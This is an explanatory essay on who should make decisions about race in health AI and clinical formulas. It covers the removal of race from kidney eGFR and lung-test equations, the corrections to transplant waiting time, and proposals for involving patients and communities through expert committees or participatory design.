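# Who should be involved in decisions about race in health AI

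## How race enters health AI, and who has a stake in it

Health AI is software that helps clinicians, hospitals and insurers make decisions about patients. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), a brief from a US health policy research organisation, lists diagnosis, treatment plans, risk prediction, medical imaging and reimbursement decisions among the uses of AI. Simple formulas did much of this work before, and often still do. They turn a few facts about a patient, such as age and a blood test result, into a number that guides treatment.

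Many of those formulas also use the patient's race. A race adjustment is a term in a formula or model that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race, so two people with identical test results can get different answers. Spirometers, which measure how much air a person can breathe out, have long used one. According to *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, most spirometers reduce the expected lung capacity by 10–15% for Black people and 4–6% for Asian people. The correction is built into the device's software, and doctors often apply it with little awareness of it. There is no standard correction for people of mixed race.

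When a spirometer corrects for race, a Black patient has to lose more lung function than a White patient before the reading is classed as abnormal. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, trace the idea to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician who used spirometer readings to argue that Black people were biologically suited to slavery. The modern correction draws heavily on a 1974 comparison of Black and White asbestos workers, which found a 13% difference in lung function but did not account for the workers' social and environmental conditions. Versions of that figure were then built into spirometers around the world, with no sign in this history that patients were consulted.

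### Four things race can do in a model

People who argue about "using race" in medicine are often arguing about different things. Race can have any of four roles:

- It can be an input. An older US calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean rated Black and Hispanic women 15–18% less likely to succeed than White women.
- A model can infer it from other data. Insurance status or a pattern of past illnesses can carry enough information about race to shift a prediction, even when nobody enters race at all.
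- It can be a category for testing. The developers of a heart-risk tool in wide use in Britain's National Health Service reported its accuracy for each ethnic group, and the figures differed clearly.
- It can be a ground for allocating care. In 2014 the US kidney transplant system began counting waiting time from a patient's first regular dialysis, where that came before joining the list, in order to help minority patients who had often spent longer on dialysis.

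Race enters the transplant example indirectly. The rule doesn't mention race, but the people who wrote it had a racial gap in mind. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023), which describes the change, reports that the difference between Black and White waitlisting rates shrank afterwards, although the overall rate fell for every group. A rule that moved patients up the list because of their race would be far more contentious.

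A model that receives race as an input is race-aware, and one that does not is race-blind. Race can still affect a race-blind model. *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026) argues that deleting race from a clinical model is not enough, because the model still learns from historically biased data. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to check whether a model is exploiting embedded race information, meaning traces of race that it uses as a shortcut without being given the label.

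Removing race as an input can also make racial gaps harder to study. *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic* (2026), part of the debate over lung tests, warns that if a formula no longer needs race, fewer clinics may record it, leaving researchers with less data.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most US patients with kidney failure, rates dialysis centres on how many of their patients die, using a formula that accounts for race among many other factors. In July 2025 the agency that runs Medicare stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including the one that care teams complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that Kalli Koukounas Green and colleagues simulated the effect on 6,895 centres, using data from 2017 to 2020. Without race and ethnicity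 in the formula, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, and about 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one, although the care was the same in both versions. The simulation does not establish which version is more accurate, and Medicare has not yet made clear how it will calculate future ratings. But the results show that removing race from a form can change a centre's rating, which could affect where patients go for treatment.

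### Race, ancestry and why race predicts health

Calling race a social category means that societies define its boundaries. People sort one another by skin colour, facial features and family history, and the rules differ between countries and change over time. For example, the US government recently added "Middle Eastern or North African" to its list of race and ethnicity categories.

Genetic ancestry, by contrast, refers to the populations from which a person's DNA descends. A person can have ancestry from several populations, in different proportions. Some diseases are more common among people with a particular ancestry, but ancestry correlates poorly with everyday racial categories, as KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* points out. In the largest recent test, researchers at All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, compared the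 self-reported race and ethnicity of more than 230,000 unrelated participants with about 2 million common genetic variants. They found gradients of variation within each self-identified group, according to *Research supports moving away from race as a risk factor* (2025), a post on a medical blog.

Race is a social category, but it can predict kidney failure or early death, mostly because societies treat people differently according to race, and this affects their health through income, housing, food, pollution and medical care. Horsfall and colleagues cite a study of 48,170 participants in a US national health survey, in which premature mortality was 60% higher among Black people than among White people. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for income, food security, education and similar conditions. Were and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted deaths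 among Black patients better after its developers added location, income, wealth, language and education.

In these cases race works as a proxy, a variable that stands in for something nobody measured directly. The best argument for keeping it in a model is that even a rough proxy may hold information that a race-blind model lacks, and less accurate predictions can harm patients. Measuring the real cause is often better, but medical records capture such causes poorly. In one US study of 10,192 people with type 2 diabetes, housing stability was an especially strong predictor of hospital admission, but it was missing from the records of 58% of the patients.

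Genetic data do not easily solve the problem either. One of the first genetic tests that US regulators approved to guide treatment, for the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, gave a null result for 20–30% of people with recent African ancestry and for no White Europeans. Later work has been more successful. For example, genetic data have improved warfarin dosing for Black patients. But Horsfall and colleagues think better social data are more promising than genetic data for heart disease and other conditions with many causes.

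### A decision about race at every step

Because race can enter a model in so many ways, there is no single point at which someone decides whether to "use" it. Were and colleagues divide a model's life cycle into six steps: purpose, population, data, development, validation and deployment. Their list of people and bodies with a stake in the outcome includes representatives of racial groups, data collectors, developers, auditors, users, regulators and policymakers. They give one list for the whole cycle and do not assign anyone to a particular step.

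Who decides at present? In the United States the answer is scattered. Medical specialty societies, the professional bodies for fields such as cardiology, developed or endorsed most of the race-based formulas now in dispute, as Cleveland Manchanda, Aikens and colleagues (2024), in *Efforts in Organized Medicine to Eliminate Harmful Race-Based Clinical Algorithms*, note. The California Health Care Foundation adds clinicians, software vendors and payers, and blames this fragmented responsibility for the survival of harmful tools. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that the most direct leverage lies with the leaders of health systems, the organisations that run hospitals and their associated clinics, because they choose which AI tools to buy, deploy and monitor. Those leaders do not appear by name on the list that Were and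 colleagues give. Roughly, decisions fall to whoever does the work at each step:

| Step | Decision about race | Who mostly decides now (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whose needs the model serves, and what race is supposed to represent in it | Developers and vendors; specialty societies for many clinical formulas |
| Population | Which racial categories to use, and who speaks for the people in them | Federal government for the standard categories; developers for the rest |
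| Data | Whether to record race, and whether to keep, drop or replace it | Agencies and health systems that collect the data; developers who prepare it |
| Development | Which definition of fairness to pursue, and at what cost in accuracy | Developers |
| Validation | How large a difference between groups is acceptable | Developers; health systems that run their own tests |
| Deployment | Whether to buy, change or withdraw the model | Health system leaders |

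The earliest decisions, such as which model to build, are the easiest to overlook. A model that seems unrelated to race, such as one that predicts any patient's risk of dying within a year, may still perform differently across racial groups. It may also be the wrong model to build first if a group with little money and poor care has more urgent problems. Were and colleagues admit that no systematic method exists for weighing one group's needs against another's. They recommend consensus where interests conflict but do not say what should happen if consensus fails.

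At the population step, they insist that the people whose records train a model have a stake in it, because those people carry its risks. For groups with little experience of such tools, they suggest choosing community representatives, who take part on behalf of a racial or ethnic group. They do not say who would choose these representatives.

US administrative databases are more likely to record race wrongly for patients who are not White, and a clerk's guess may differ from the patient's own answer. Models can also be trained to predict the wrong thing. One that predicts medical costs as a stand-in for medical need will underestimate the needs of people who need care but do not get it. Developers can respond by deleting race, adding social information, giving more weight to under-represented groups or generating artificial records to fill the gaps. Each of these remedies has drawbacks.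 Badly generated artificial records, for instance, can widen the differences in performance between groups. As a rule of thumb, Were and colleagues suggest including race only when it can make the model fairer and when its role and meaning in the data are clear.

The hardest choice comes during development, because "fair" has several mathematical definitions and a model cannot satisfy all of them at once. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and in both groups a model catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. Among 1,000 people in the first group, it flags 240, of whom 160 are sick, so two-thirds of the flags are correct. Among 1,000 people in the second group, it flags 170, of whom only 80 are sick, so most of the flags are wrong, even though the model's error rates are the same in both groups. A developer could instead make flags equally reliable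 for both groups, but the error rates would then differ. Were and colleagues want interested parties to help settle trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. They also raise the possibility of separate models for separate racial groups where a single model serves some of them badly.

Before a model goes live, they recommend running it silently, so that it makes predictions about local patients that clinicians don't see. Outside auditors should examine it, and the hospital should keep monitoring it because patients and practices change. The recommendations also draw on the public health principle of leveling up rather than leveling down, which means that nobody should close a gap by making care worse for the group that was doing better. All of this takes money and staff, which institutions that serve disadvantaged patients are the least likely to have, so the places with the most at stake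 in the last two steps may be the least able to carry them out.

### Degrees of involvement

"Involving" patients or communities in these decisions can mean anything from giving them a leaflet to giving them a veto. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in US federal urban programmes, set out the standard way to distinguish forms of involvement. Her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks them by how much power they give participants.

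Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win people's support or correct their attitudes. Arnstein did not count these as participation. The next three are informing, in which people learn what others have decided or plan to decide; consultation, in which they give their views; and placation, in which a few of them get seats on a committee that somebody else controls. Arnstein called these three tokenism, since those in charge can listen politely and then do what they already intended. Citizens start to gain power at partnership, where both sides negotiate and share the decision. Delegated power gives citizens a majority or a veto, and citizen control puts them in charge.

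In a hospital, a notice that the emergency department uses a race-aware model counts as informing, and a patient survey about the model counts as consultation. A community advisory board, a standing group of patients or residents who advise an institution, is usually placation at most, because it seldom has the power to decide. CERCA, a New York City coalition working to end race adjustment, has set up such boards. Giving patients real votes on the committee that approves models would be partnership. A community that could refuse developers access to its health records would have delegated power.

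Much of what Were and colleagues ask for falls on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder. They want developers to "gather inputs" from racial groups, which is consultation, though elsewhere they speak of collaborative partnerships. The ladder measures how much power patients have, not whether giving them more leads to better medicine. Arnstein also conceded that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, which makes it hard to place "the Black community" on one rung.

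### Where the removal of race stands in late 2026

Many of the people who now make these decisions have been taking race out. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. Vyas and Levy's *From Recommendation to Reality* (2026) counts at least eight algorithms that have lost their race adjustment since 2020. That is a small share of the total. The trade magazine For The Record cites a study that identified 48 clinical calculators using race, of which only seven had changed. Examples in the National Academies report, some of them now retired, span nine specialties and include tools for fracture risk, urinary infections and heart surgery.

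Obstetrics and kidney medicine were the first fields to remove race from their calculators, by 2021. The new calculator for birth after a caesarean replaced race with clinical facts such as chronic high blood pressure and performed just as well. Cardiology followed in March 2026, when the two main US heart associations replaced their 2013 risk calculator, which had separate equations by race, with a set of race-free equations called PREVENT. The physician LaShyra Nolen describes the change in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026). She welcomes it and notes that race-based guidance for treating heart failure remains. PREVENT matched the older tool's accuracy across racial groups, but Horsfall and colleagues report that it halved high-risk estimates for Black adults (from 10.9% to 5.1%), and some cardiologists fear that fewer Black adults will receive preventive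 drugs such as statins.

Lung medicine has been slower. The American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body in the field, endorsed race-neutral equations in 2023. In early 2024, 54% of the lung specialists surveyed for *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) said their laboratory had switched. Only 66 people replied, nearly all at academic centres, so the national figure was probably lower. Vyas and Levy attribute the delay to the new investment laboratories need, whereas a web calculator needs only an update. They also cite the lack of a gold-standard measurement of lung function that could show which equation is right.

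The Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to former US military personnel, suspended its switch to the new equations after two studies appeared. One forecast a shift of disability benefits towards Black veterans. In the other, surgeons read hypothetical cases, and the new equations cut the share of Black patients they would refer for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%. Vyas and Levy reply that the old equations already do documented harm by delaying diagnosis, and that surgeons can learn to interpret the new numbers. On the evidence so far, their argument about diagnosis is the stronger one. The concern about surgery is harder to dismiss because it depends on how surgeons respond to the new numbers in practice.

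Some institutions have acted without waiting for their specialties to do so. A group of health systems around Philadelphia dropped race from its kidney, lung, caesarean and pregnancy anaemia tools, according to DELCO.Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). Federal rules add legal pressure. They have required "reasonable efforts" against discriminatory tools since May 2025, although Runquist describes federal requirements as narrowing.

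Much of the evidence on how removing race from clinical formulas affects patients is still missing. In *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, Mensah (2026) discusses a study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. Using a race-free kidney formula left their heart-risk categories almost unchanged, but the participants were mostly healthy and 44 years old on average, so few were near a threshold where the formula could matter. Mensah supports the change and wants studies that follow people over time and record who falls ill.

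Efforts to remove race have so far dealt mainly with formulas, where the race term is easy to find and delete. A machine-learning model that has learned to infer race from thousands of other variables has no such term, so someone has to decide what to look for and how much of it to tolerate.

Five proposals for who should make decisions about race in health AI have serious support. One would leave the decisions to expert clinical bodies that include patients. Another would have developers design models with the communities the models will affect. A third would give those communities control over data about race, so that nobody could build with it without their agreement. The other two would rely on existing authorities, either regulators and legislators, who can set binding rules, or the hospitals and local health authorities that choose the tools and see the patients.

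## The case for expert clinical bodies with patient members

People who want expert clinical bodies to decide about race argue that a formula used across a whole country needs one standard, set by people who can judge the evidence. Someone with kidney disease may have blood drawn in an emergency department, at a family doctor's office and at a commercial laboratory within the same year, and the results are only useful together if they mean the same thing. Supporters also want patients to help set the standard, because patients live with the result. In practice this usually means a committee appointed by specialty societies, made up mostly of doctors and scientists, with a few patients.

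Their best example is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, a measure of kidney function that laboratories calculate from a blood test. A lower figure means worse kidney function. US laboratories measure creatinine, the substance used to calculate the estimate, more than 250 million times a year, according to *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2021), the interim report of the committee that reviewed the formula. Doctors use eGFR to choose drug doses, decide whether certain scans are safe for a patient and refer people for transplants. Federal agencies use it to track kidney disease. When the committee met, almost every laboratory gave one estimate for African American patients and another for everyone else.

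### How race got into the formula

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood, so a high level suggests that the kidneys are failing. It is an imperfect sign because muscular people make more creatinine and diet also affects the level. Measuring filtration directly takes an infusion and carefully timed samples, which is too laborious for routine use. Researchers therefore measure filtration directly in a few thousand people and look for a formula that predicts it from creatinine and a few other facts.

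The 1999 formula came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease Study, a trial of low-protein diets. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) reports that the investigators fitted it to 1,070 patients and checked it on another 558. Black patients had higher creatinine than White patients of the same age, sex and measured kidney function. The investigators pointed to earlier reports of greater muscle mass in Black people and added a race term that multiplied Black patients' results by about 1.2. A 2009 formula, fitted to ten pooled studies, lowered the multiplier to 1.16. Many people saw the race term as progress at the time, since one of the first formulas had used data from only 249 men.

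Suppose the 2009 formula gives an eGFR of 18 before the race term. The reported eGFR would be 18 for a White patient and 20.9 for a Black patient (18 × 1.16 = 20.88). The 1999 multiplier would have given 21.6 for the Black patient. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or less, so only the White patient qualifies. A Black patient's unadjusted eGFR had to fall to about 17.2 to qualify.

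The example doesn't prove that the formula was wrong. If Black patients with that much creatinine have better kidney function on average, then 20.9 is the better estimate and the two patients are not equally ill. If the gap in the studies came from something else, such as diet or the way researchers chose and labelled participants, the race term kept sick people off the list. Delgado and colleagues accepted that US studies show a gap in creatinine, but wrote that nobody understands why. They also wrote that nobody had conclusively traced racial disparities in kidney care to the race term.

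### Students and local fixes

The pressure to change the formula came largely from people lower in the medical hierarchy. At Harvard Medical School, students asked the kidney specialist Melanie Hoenig what a doctor should do with a multiracial patient, and why the formula assumed better kidney function in a group with so much kidney failure. Their questions made her stop and think, according to AAMC, the association of US medical schools. Her hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, dropped the race term in 2017. Titus (2021), a journalist writing in the pathologists' magazine CAP Today, reports that it is widely considered the first institution to do so.

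Others followed in the summer of 2020, when protests over racism had spread across the country. Medical students petitioned their own universities, and APAMSA, a national association of Asian Pacific American medical students, signed a petition that took the demand to the two leading kidney organisations: the National Kidney Foundation, which represents patients as well as professionals, and the American Society of Nephrology, a society of kidney specialists. Chi-yuan Hsu, head of kidney medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, later gave "a lot of credit to the activists who pushed us" in an article from the university.

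The Boston hospital's experience was encouraging. Before the change, 26% of its Black patients and 70% of its White patients got onto the transplant list before they needed dialysis. The figure for Black patients rose steadily afterwards. Only nine people gained waiting time as a direct result, by an average of 476 days, but the change had cost the hospital very little.

Other local fixes went less well. A small group of staff and trainees persuaded the laboratory at San Francisco's public hospital to stop mentioning race, but it kept both old numbers and relabelled them "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass". Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, told Titus that this "stereotyped ethnic groups even more". By then, a Black patient's eGFR could depend on which hospital drew the blood. In April 2021 the two kidney organisations urged institutions not to change their formulas until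 a national recommendation was ready, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported.

Nobody disputes that the patchwork was confusing. But if the critics of the race term were right, asking everyone to wait also harmed Black patients near the threshold.

### Who sat on the committee

The two organisations announced their task force in July 2020. The National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN form joint task force* (2020) lists all 14 members. Powe and Cynthia Delgado, another San Francisco kidney specialist, chaired the task force. The other members were mostly kidney doctors, along with a clinical chemist, a pharmacist and an epidemiologist from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

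The eGFR task force's 14 members made the decision. Titus reports that the task force heard testimony from 97 experts over 16 sessions. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes the task force itself as "consisting of 97 experts and patients".

The leaders of the two organisations picked the chairs and the first members. The chairs then suggested adding patients, an expert on drug dosing and an expert on public health surveillance. Delgado and colleagues say patients were included because any change could affect patients' health. Nobody was paid for serving.

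The two patients were Glenda Roberts, who worked on patient engagement at a kidney research institute in Seattle, and Curtis Warfield, a quality analyst for the state of Indiana who also mentored other patients for the National Kidney Foundation. Both had received kidney transplants. They moderated the session on patients' perspectives and helped write the committee's agreed statements. In Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (2021), Warfield recalled that the committee wanted to know the patient's view, what they understood about the calculation, and how it felt to have one formula for African Americans and another for everyone else. These are good questions, but in asking them the committee treated patients mainly as people who could describe an experience. It is also unclear whether two people can represent all Black kidney patients.

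### How it reached a recommendation

At the first meeting, members told one another which way they were leaning. They also agreed to keep their deliberations confidential and to stay off social media, so that people would speak frankly. They met weekly by video and split the work into three phases: clarifying the problem and the evidence, evaluating the alternatives, and making recommendations.

The first phase produced 30 agreed statements. Members labelled their claims as evidence or as value. For example, they labelled as evidence the claim that African Americans have higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function, and as value the claim that an equation should not be less accurate for one race than for another.

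They also listed 26 possible approaches. One kept the existing formulas. Others used the same formulas but hid the race label, gave everyone the non-Black result, or gave everyone the Black result. Another blended the two results according to the share of African Americans in the local population. The rest included equations built without race from the start, and equations based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood, whose existing formula had no race term.

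In January 2021 the task force held three public forums, one for students and trainees, one for professionals, and one for patients, families and other members of the public. It heard from about 450 people in all. The National Kidney Foundation and American Society of Nephrology's *Public Forums to Provide Input to eGFR Joint Task Force* (2020) also invited written comments but barred the press.

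In April 2021 the two organisations described a three-step process, according to Healio (2021), a medical news site: agree to replace race-based equations, review the difficulties, then recommend the best replacement. The committee's list still included the old formulas, but its sponsors had already said publicly that race should be removed, and the committee spent the remaining months deciding how to do it.

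The committee compared the options on six points:

- whether laboratories could run the test and get consistent results
- how easily they could adopt it
- how diverse the people behind the equation were
- how well it matched measured kidney function
- what it would do to care, research and the tracking of disease
- how well it served patients

The committee ruled out many approaches because their study populations were not diverse enough. Of 12 approaches without race, seven came from study populations with no Black participants. The committee narrowed the field to five and published its choice in September 2021, after more than 40 sessions. It told laboratories to immediately adopt a new creatinine formula that omits race. It also called for more research and much wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm results in people who have kidney disease or are at risk of it.

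Powe and Delgado told Healio that members never held a unified vote on every issue because they were split on some of the options. Powe said they had nonetheless found a solution "that all of us embraced". With no votes and no public minutes, an outsider can't tell how close the alternatives came to being chosen, or whether the patients changed anyone's mind.

Some critics thought the task force's work was unnecessary. The kidney specialist Vanessa Grubbs complained in *the end of Black kidney function* that it had taken eight months to reach "a no-brainer decision", after the specialty had ignored the issue for nearly 20 years. She was referring to the decision to drop race, which was much easier than choosing a replacement.

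### Dropping race and refitting the formula

Deleting the race multiplier takes race out of the formula but leaves every other number tuned to people who are not Black. Refitting the formula means recalculating all the numbers from the original patients' data, without including race. The refitted formula gives results between those the old one gave with and without the multiplier.

The study used data from the 8,254 people on whom the 2009 formula was developed, 31.5% of them Black, and tested the result on 4,050 others. Titus gives the main results. Errors are in the usual eGFR units, and the last two columns show how many people the formula placed in the correct stage of kidney disease.

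| Formula | Typical error, Black patients | Typical error, other patients | Correct stage, Black patients | Correct stage, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 63% | 69% |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 59% | 69% |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 62% | 67% |

Deleting the multiplier, as the first hospitals had done, was the least accurate option for Black patients. This is the best evidence in the case for expert bodies. The students had spotted a real problem, but the quickest remedy would have misclassified more of the people they wanted to help. Showing this took statisticians with access to measured kidney function.

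However, the table also shows that the new formula the committee chose is about as far off for Black patients as the old one was, in the opposite direction, and is less accurate for everyone else. For two patients with the same kidney function, one Black and one not, the old formula would typically have given the Black patient a result about 3 points higher, while the new one gives a result about 7.5 points lower.

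Lesley Inker, who led the refitting, defended it by saying that it does not disproportionately affect any one group. That is true in the sense that the two groups now have errors of similar size. A low reading also tends to get a patient to a specialist sooner, which matters for a group that has often seen one late. But it can also lead to a smaller dose of a drug, or to someone being turned down as a kidney donor. The committee knew this, and warned that conclusive evidence on outcomes would probably take years.

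Inker was a member of the task force, and Powe belonged to the group that built the new equation. This overlap let the task force recommend the equation on the day it was published, but it also meant that some of the people judging the options had helped produce the one chosen.

Cystatin C partly resolves the dilemma. Formulas that combine it with creatinine are more accurate for both groups, and the gap between the groups is smaller. In 2021, however, only about 2% of US laboratories could run the test themselves, and Medicare paid $18.52 for it, against $5.12 for creatinine (2020 rates). So the committee recommended testing creatinine for everyone and adding cystatin C for patients who most needed a precise result.

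### The case for keeping race

The fullest argument against the decision is *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (2023), by Paul Williams, a life scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Williams points out that the old formula was designed to give Black and non-Black patients the same treatment at the same level of measured kidney function. Comparing two patients with the same creatinine, as in the example of 18 and 20.9, doesn't show whether it did so, because patients with the same creatinine can have different kidney function.

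He also rejects the argument that race has no place in the formula because it is a social category. He writes that a statistical predictor only needs to predict, and that nobody objects to including age or sex. He thinks greater average muscle mass is a plausible reason for the difference, and cites a French study in which lower-back muscle, measured on scans, accounted for almost all of the gap in creatinine between Black and White patients. The multiplier itself came from measured kidney function, not from a theory about muscle.

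Williams cites a projection that the new formula would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults and move another 4.59 million to a milder stage. Under the same projection, 434,000 Black adults would gain a diagnosis and 584,000 would move to a more severe stage. He would prefer separate equations for Black and non-Black patients, which he says would give the least biased estimates for both.

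Mohottige and colleagues had already answered some of this. In the 1999 study, staff assigned race by looking at people's skin, and the analysis counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 "other" participants as White. The early studies of muscle mass had serious flaws, including recruiting whoever was convenient. The race term also makes estimates less accurate for Black people in several other countries, including South Africa and Ghana, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it captures something Black people have in common.

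In reply to the last point, Williams argues that Black Americans carry more muscle than Black people in Africa, with an average fat-free mass of 58.6 kg in the United States and 47.5 kg in Ghana. He may well be right, but this weakens his case for using race. If the difference lies in muscle, race is a proxy for muscle that works in one country and fails in another, and it will also fail for many individuals within the United States. A test that depends less on muscle would be better, which is why the committee wanted cystatin C tests used more.

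Williams is right about the averages, though. Separate equations would fit the two groups in the US studies more closely than the formula the committee chose. The members said that an equation should not be less accurate for one race than for another, but that standard doesn't obviously favour the new formula over the old. They gave up a little accuracy for a formula that treats no patient differently by race, and they had reasons for doing so that would not appear in a table of errors.

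His charge that nobody tested the arguments against the race term is unfair. The task force heard from Andrew Levey, whose research had produced the 1999 formula, and held a session on body composition. But it deliberated in private, so its members can show sceptics little evidence of how they weighed what they heard.

### Giving back waiting time

The task force could only make recommendations. Powe told Titus that every institution should look at the evidence and decide for itself whether the new approach was better. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for organ transplants in the United States, could require a change, and from 27 July 2022 it banned race-based eGFR in decisions about who qualifies for waiting time.

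That helped future patients but not those who had already lost waiting time. The network's Minority Affairs Committee, which looks after the interests of minority patients in transplant policy, worked with its Kidney Transplantation Committee on a proposal for them. Hospitals would search old records for the date on which a Black patient would have qualified without the race term, and backdate the patient's waiting time to that day. The board approved the plan unanimously in December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

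Every transplant centre had a year to tell all its waiting patients about the policy, work out who was eligible, apply for the corrections and confirm that it had finished. Few other decisions about race in medicine have gone as far as this one, in which an expert body in effect admitted that the old rule had harmed particular people and ordered the only compensation it could give them, credit for waiting time.

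The work was slow and uneven. Obayemi and colleagues followed it at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where the network had identified 274 Black patients as candidates for a correction. Of these, 109 received extra time, with a median of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21. Another 104 received none because the centre could not find the laboratory results it needed. The remaining 61 had already received a transplant, left the list or died.

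The missing records are a serious flaw in the design. Patients have blood tests in many places, and no central archive holds the results. Obayemi and colleagues also mention reports that some clinics had deleted the old race-based figures, which patients now needed as evidence. Patients with the most scattered care were probably the least able to prove their loss. Nationally, researchers at the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus found that 32% of Black candidate listings received a correction in the first year.

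The best evidence so far on whether the policy led to more transplants comes from a national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026. It covered 181,314 transplant candidates (HealthDay, 2026), of whom 56,344 were Black (BlackDoctor, *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates*). The researchers used an interrupted time series, tracking transplant rates from January 2022 to June 2025 and looking for a break in the trend when the policy began.

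The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to Boston Medical Center, one of the hospitals involved in the study. By then, more than 21,000 people had received corrections to their waiting time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a median gain of 1.7 years, the same as in Chicago. An ordinary wait is three to five years.

Two further results, from HCPLive (2026), make it more likely that the policy caused the increase. Transplants from living donors did not change significantly in either group, as expected, because they don't depend on waiting time. Transplants from deceased donors did not change significantly among candidates who were not Black. This second result also matters for fairness, because donated kidneys are scarce and moving one patient up the list moves others down. If other patients lost transplants because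 of the correction, the losses were spread too thinly for the study to detect.

The results call for caution because the policy was not randomly assigned and transplant rates were already rising slightly. The period before the policy lasted only a year, and the ban on race-based eGFR began midway through it, so the earlier trend is hard to estimate. Boston Medical Center's announcement gives no time period for the 5.3 figure, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The study counted transplants, and longer-term outcomes remain to be studied.

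The evaluators also had ties to the policy. Martha Pavlakis, the senior author, chaired the network's kidney committee while centres carried out the correction, according to an OPTN policy page. Nwamaka Eneanya, another author, had been a member of the eGFR task force. These ties don't make the finding wrong, and few people know the data better, but an independent team should still repeat the analysis.

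### Lung tests and the limits of a committee

The American Thoracic Society used a lighter procedure for its 2023 decision on lung tests. It brought clinicians and researchers together for a workshop in 2021, kept discussing new studies as they appeared, and then recommended replacing the race-specific equations with a single averaged one. It also faced outside pressure, some of it from New York. In its official statement, the society warned that the change could do harm and called for involving groups that had not been at the workshop. The kidney task force had at least held its public forums before it decided.

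The lung specialists also had a harder problem than the kidney committee. The committee could check each formula against directly measured kidney function and debate the size of its errors. There is no comparable standard for how a healthy lung should perform, so expertise can settle less. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies, an umbrella group for the US societies, has since brought its members together to work on race in clinical algorithms under the name Encoding Equity. Many of them will face problems more like the lung specialists' than the kidney committee's.

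Another weakness is that whoever convenes a committee also sets its question. The kidney task force had to examine a formula, and it did so carefully. Yet Powe himself told Healio that a risk-based system that gave early care to the people most likely to develop kidney failure could do much more than "tweaking the equation". Stanford University's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* reached a similar view, and pointed to income, insurance and access to care as more likely causes of the disparities. A panel with different members might have started with those causes.

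It is also unclear how well the approach would work for AI. The kidney formula had four inputs, it was public, and every laboratory could use the same version. Replacing it still took 14 months from the announcement of the task force. A hospital may run dozens of models, some of them secret. Vendors update these models, and they behave differently from one site to the next. No national committee could review them all in this way. Specialty societies could set the tests that any model in their field must pass, including the largest acceptable error for each racial group, but developers and hospitals would still have to run those tests and act on the results.

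## The case for designing models with affected communities

In participatory design, the people a system will affect help build it, so they have a say in its purpose and features instead of only reviewing the finished product. Supporters think patients should be involved much earlier than they were with eGFR, where the race term was already 21 years old when two patients joined the task force to discuss it.

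Developers of health AI rarely involve affected communities in design. *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health* (Abejirinde, Itanyi et al., 2025) cites a review that searched 10,880 papers on AI in health care and found only 21 that mentioned community involvement at any stage.

### The birth calculator

The old US calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean is a good test of the idea. Doctors used it to estimate a woman's chance of a vaginal birth if she tried labour for her next baby instead of planning another caesarean. If labour goes well, she avoids surgery, but otherwise she usually has an unplanned caesarean, which is riskier than a planned one.

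Suppose a White woman's estimate was 65%. If the calculator took 15–18% off that figure for Black and Hispanic women, an otherwise identical Black or Hispanic woman would have got about 53–55%. A doctor who recommends labour only above 60% would recommend it to the first woman but not the second.

Citing interview-based research, Horsfall and colleagues write that if patients had led the design, race might never have gone into the calculator, where it led to unequal counselling. The claim is plausible, but nobody can test it. Patients might have accepted the race term if a statistician had told them it made the estimate more accurate.

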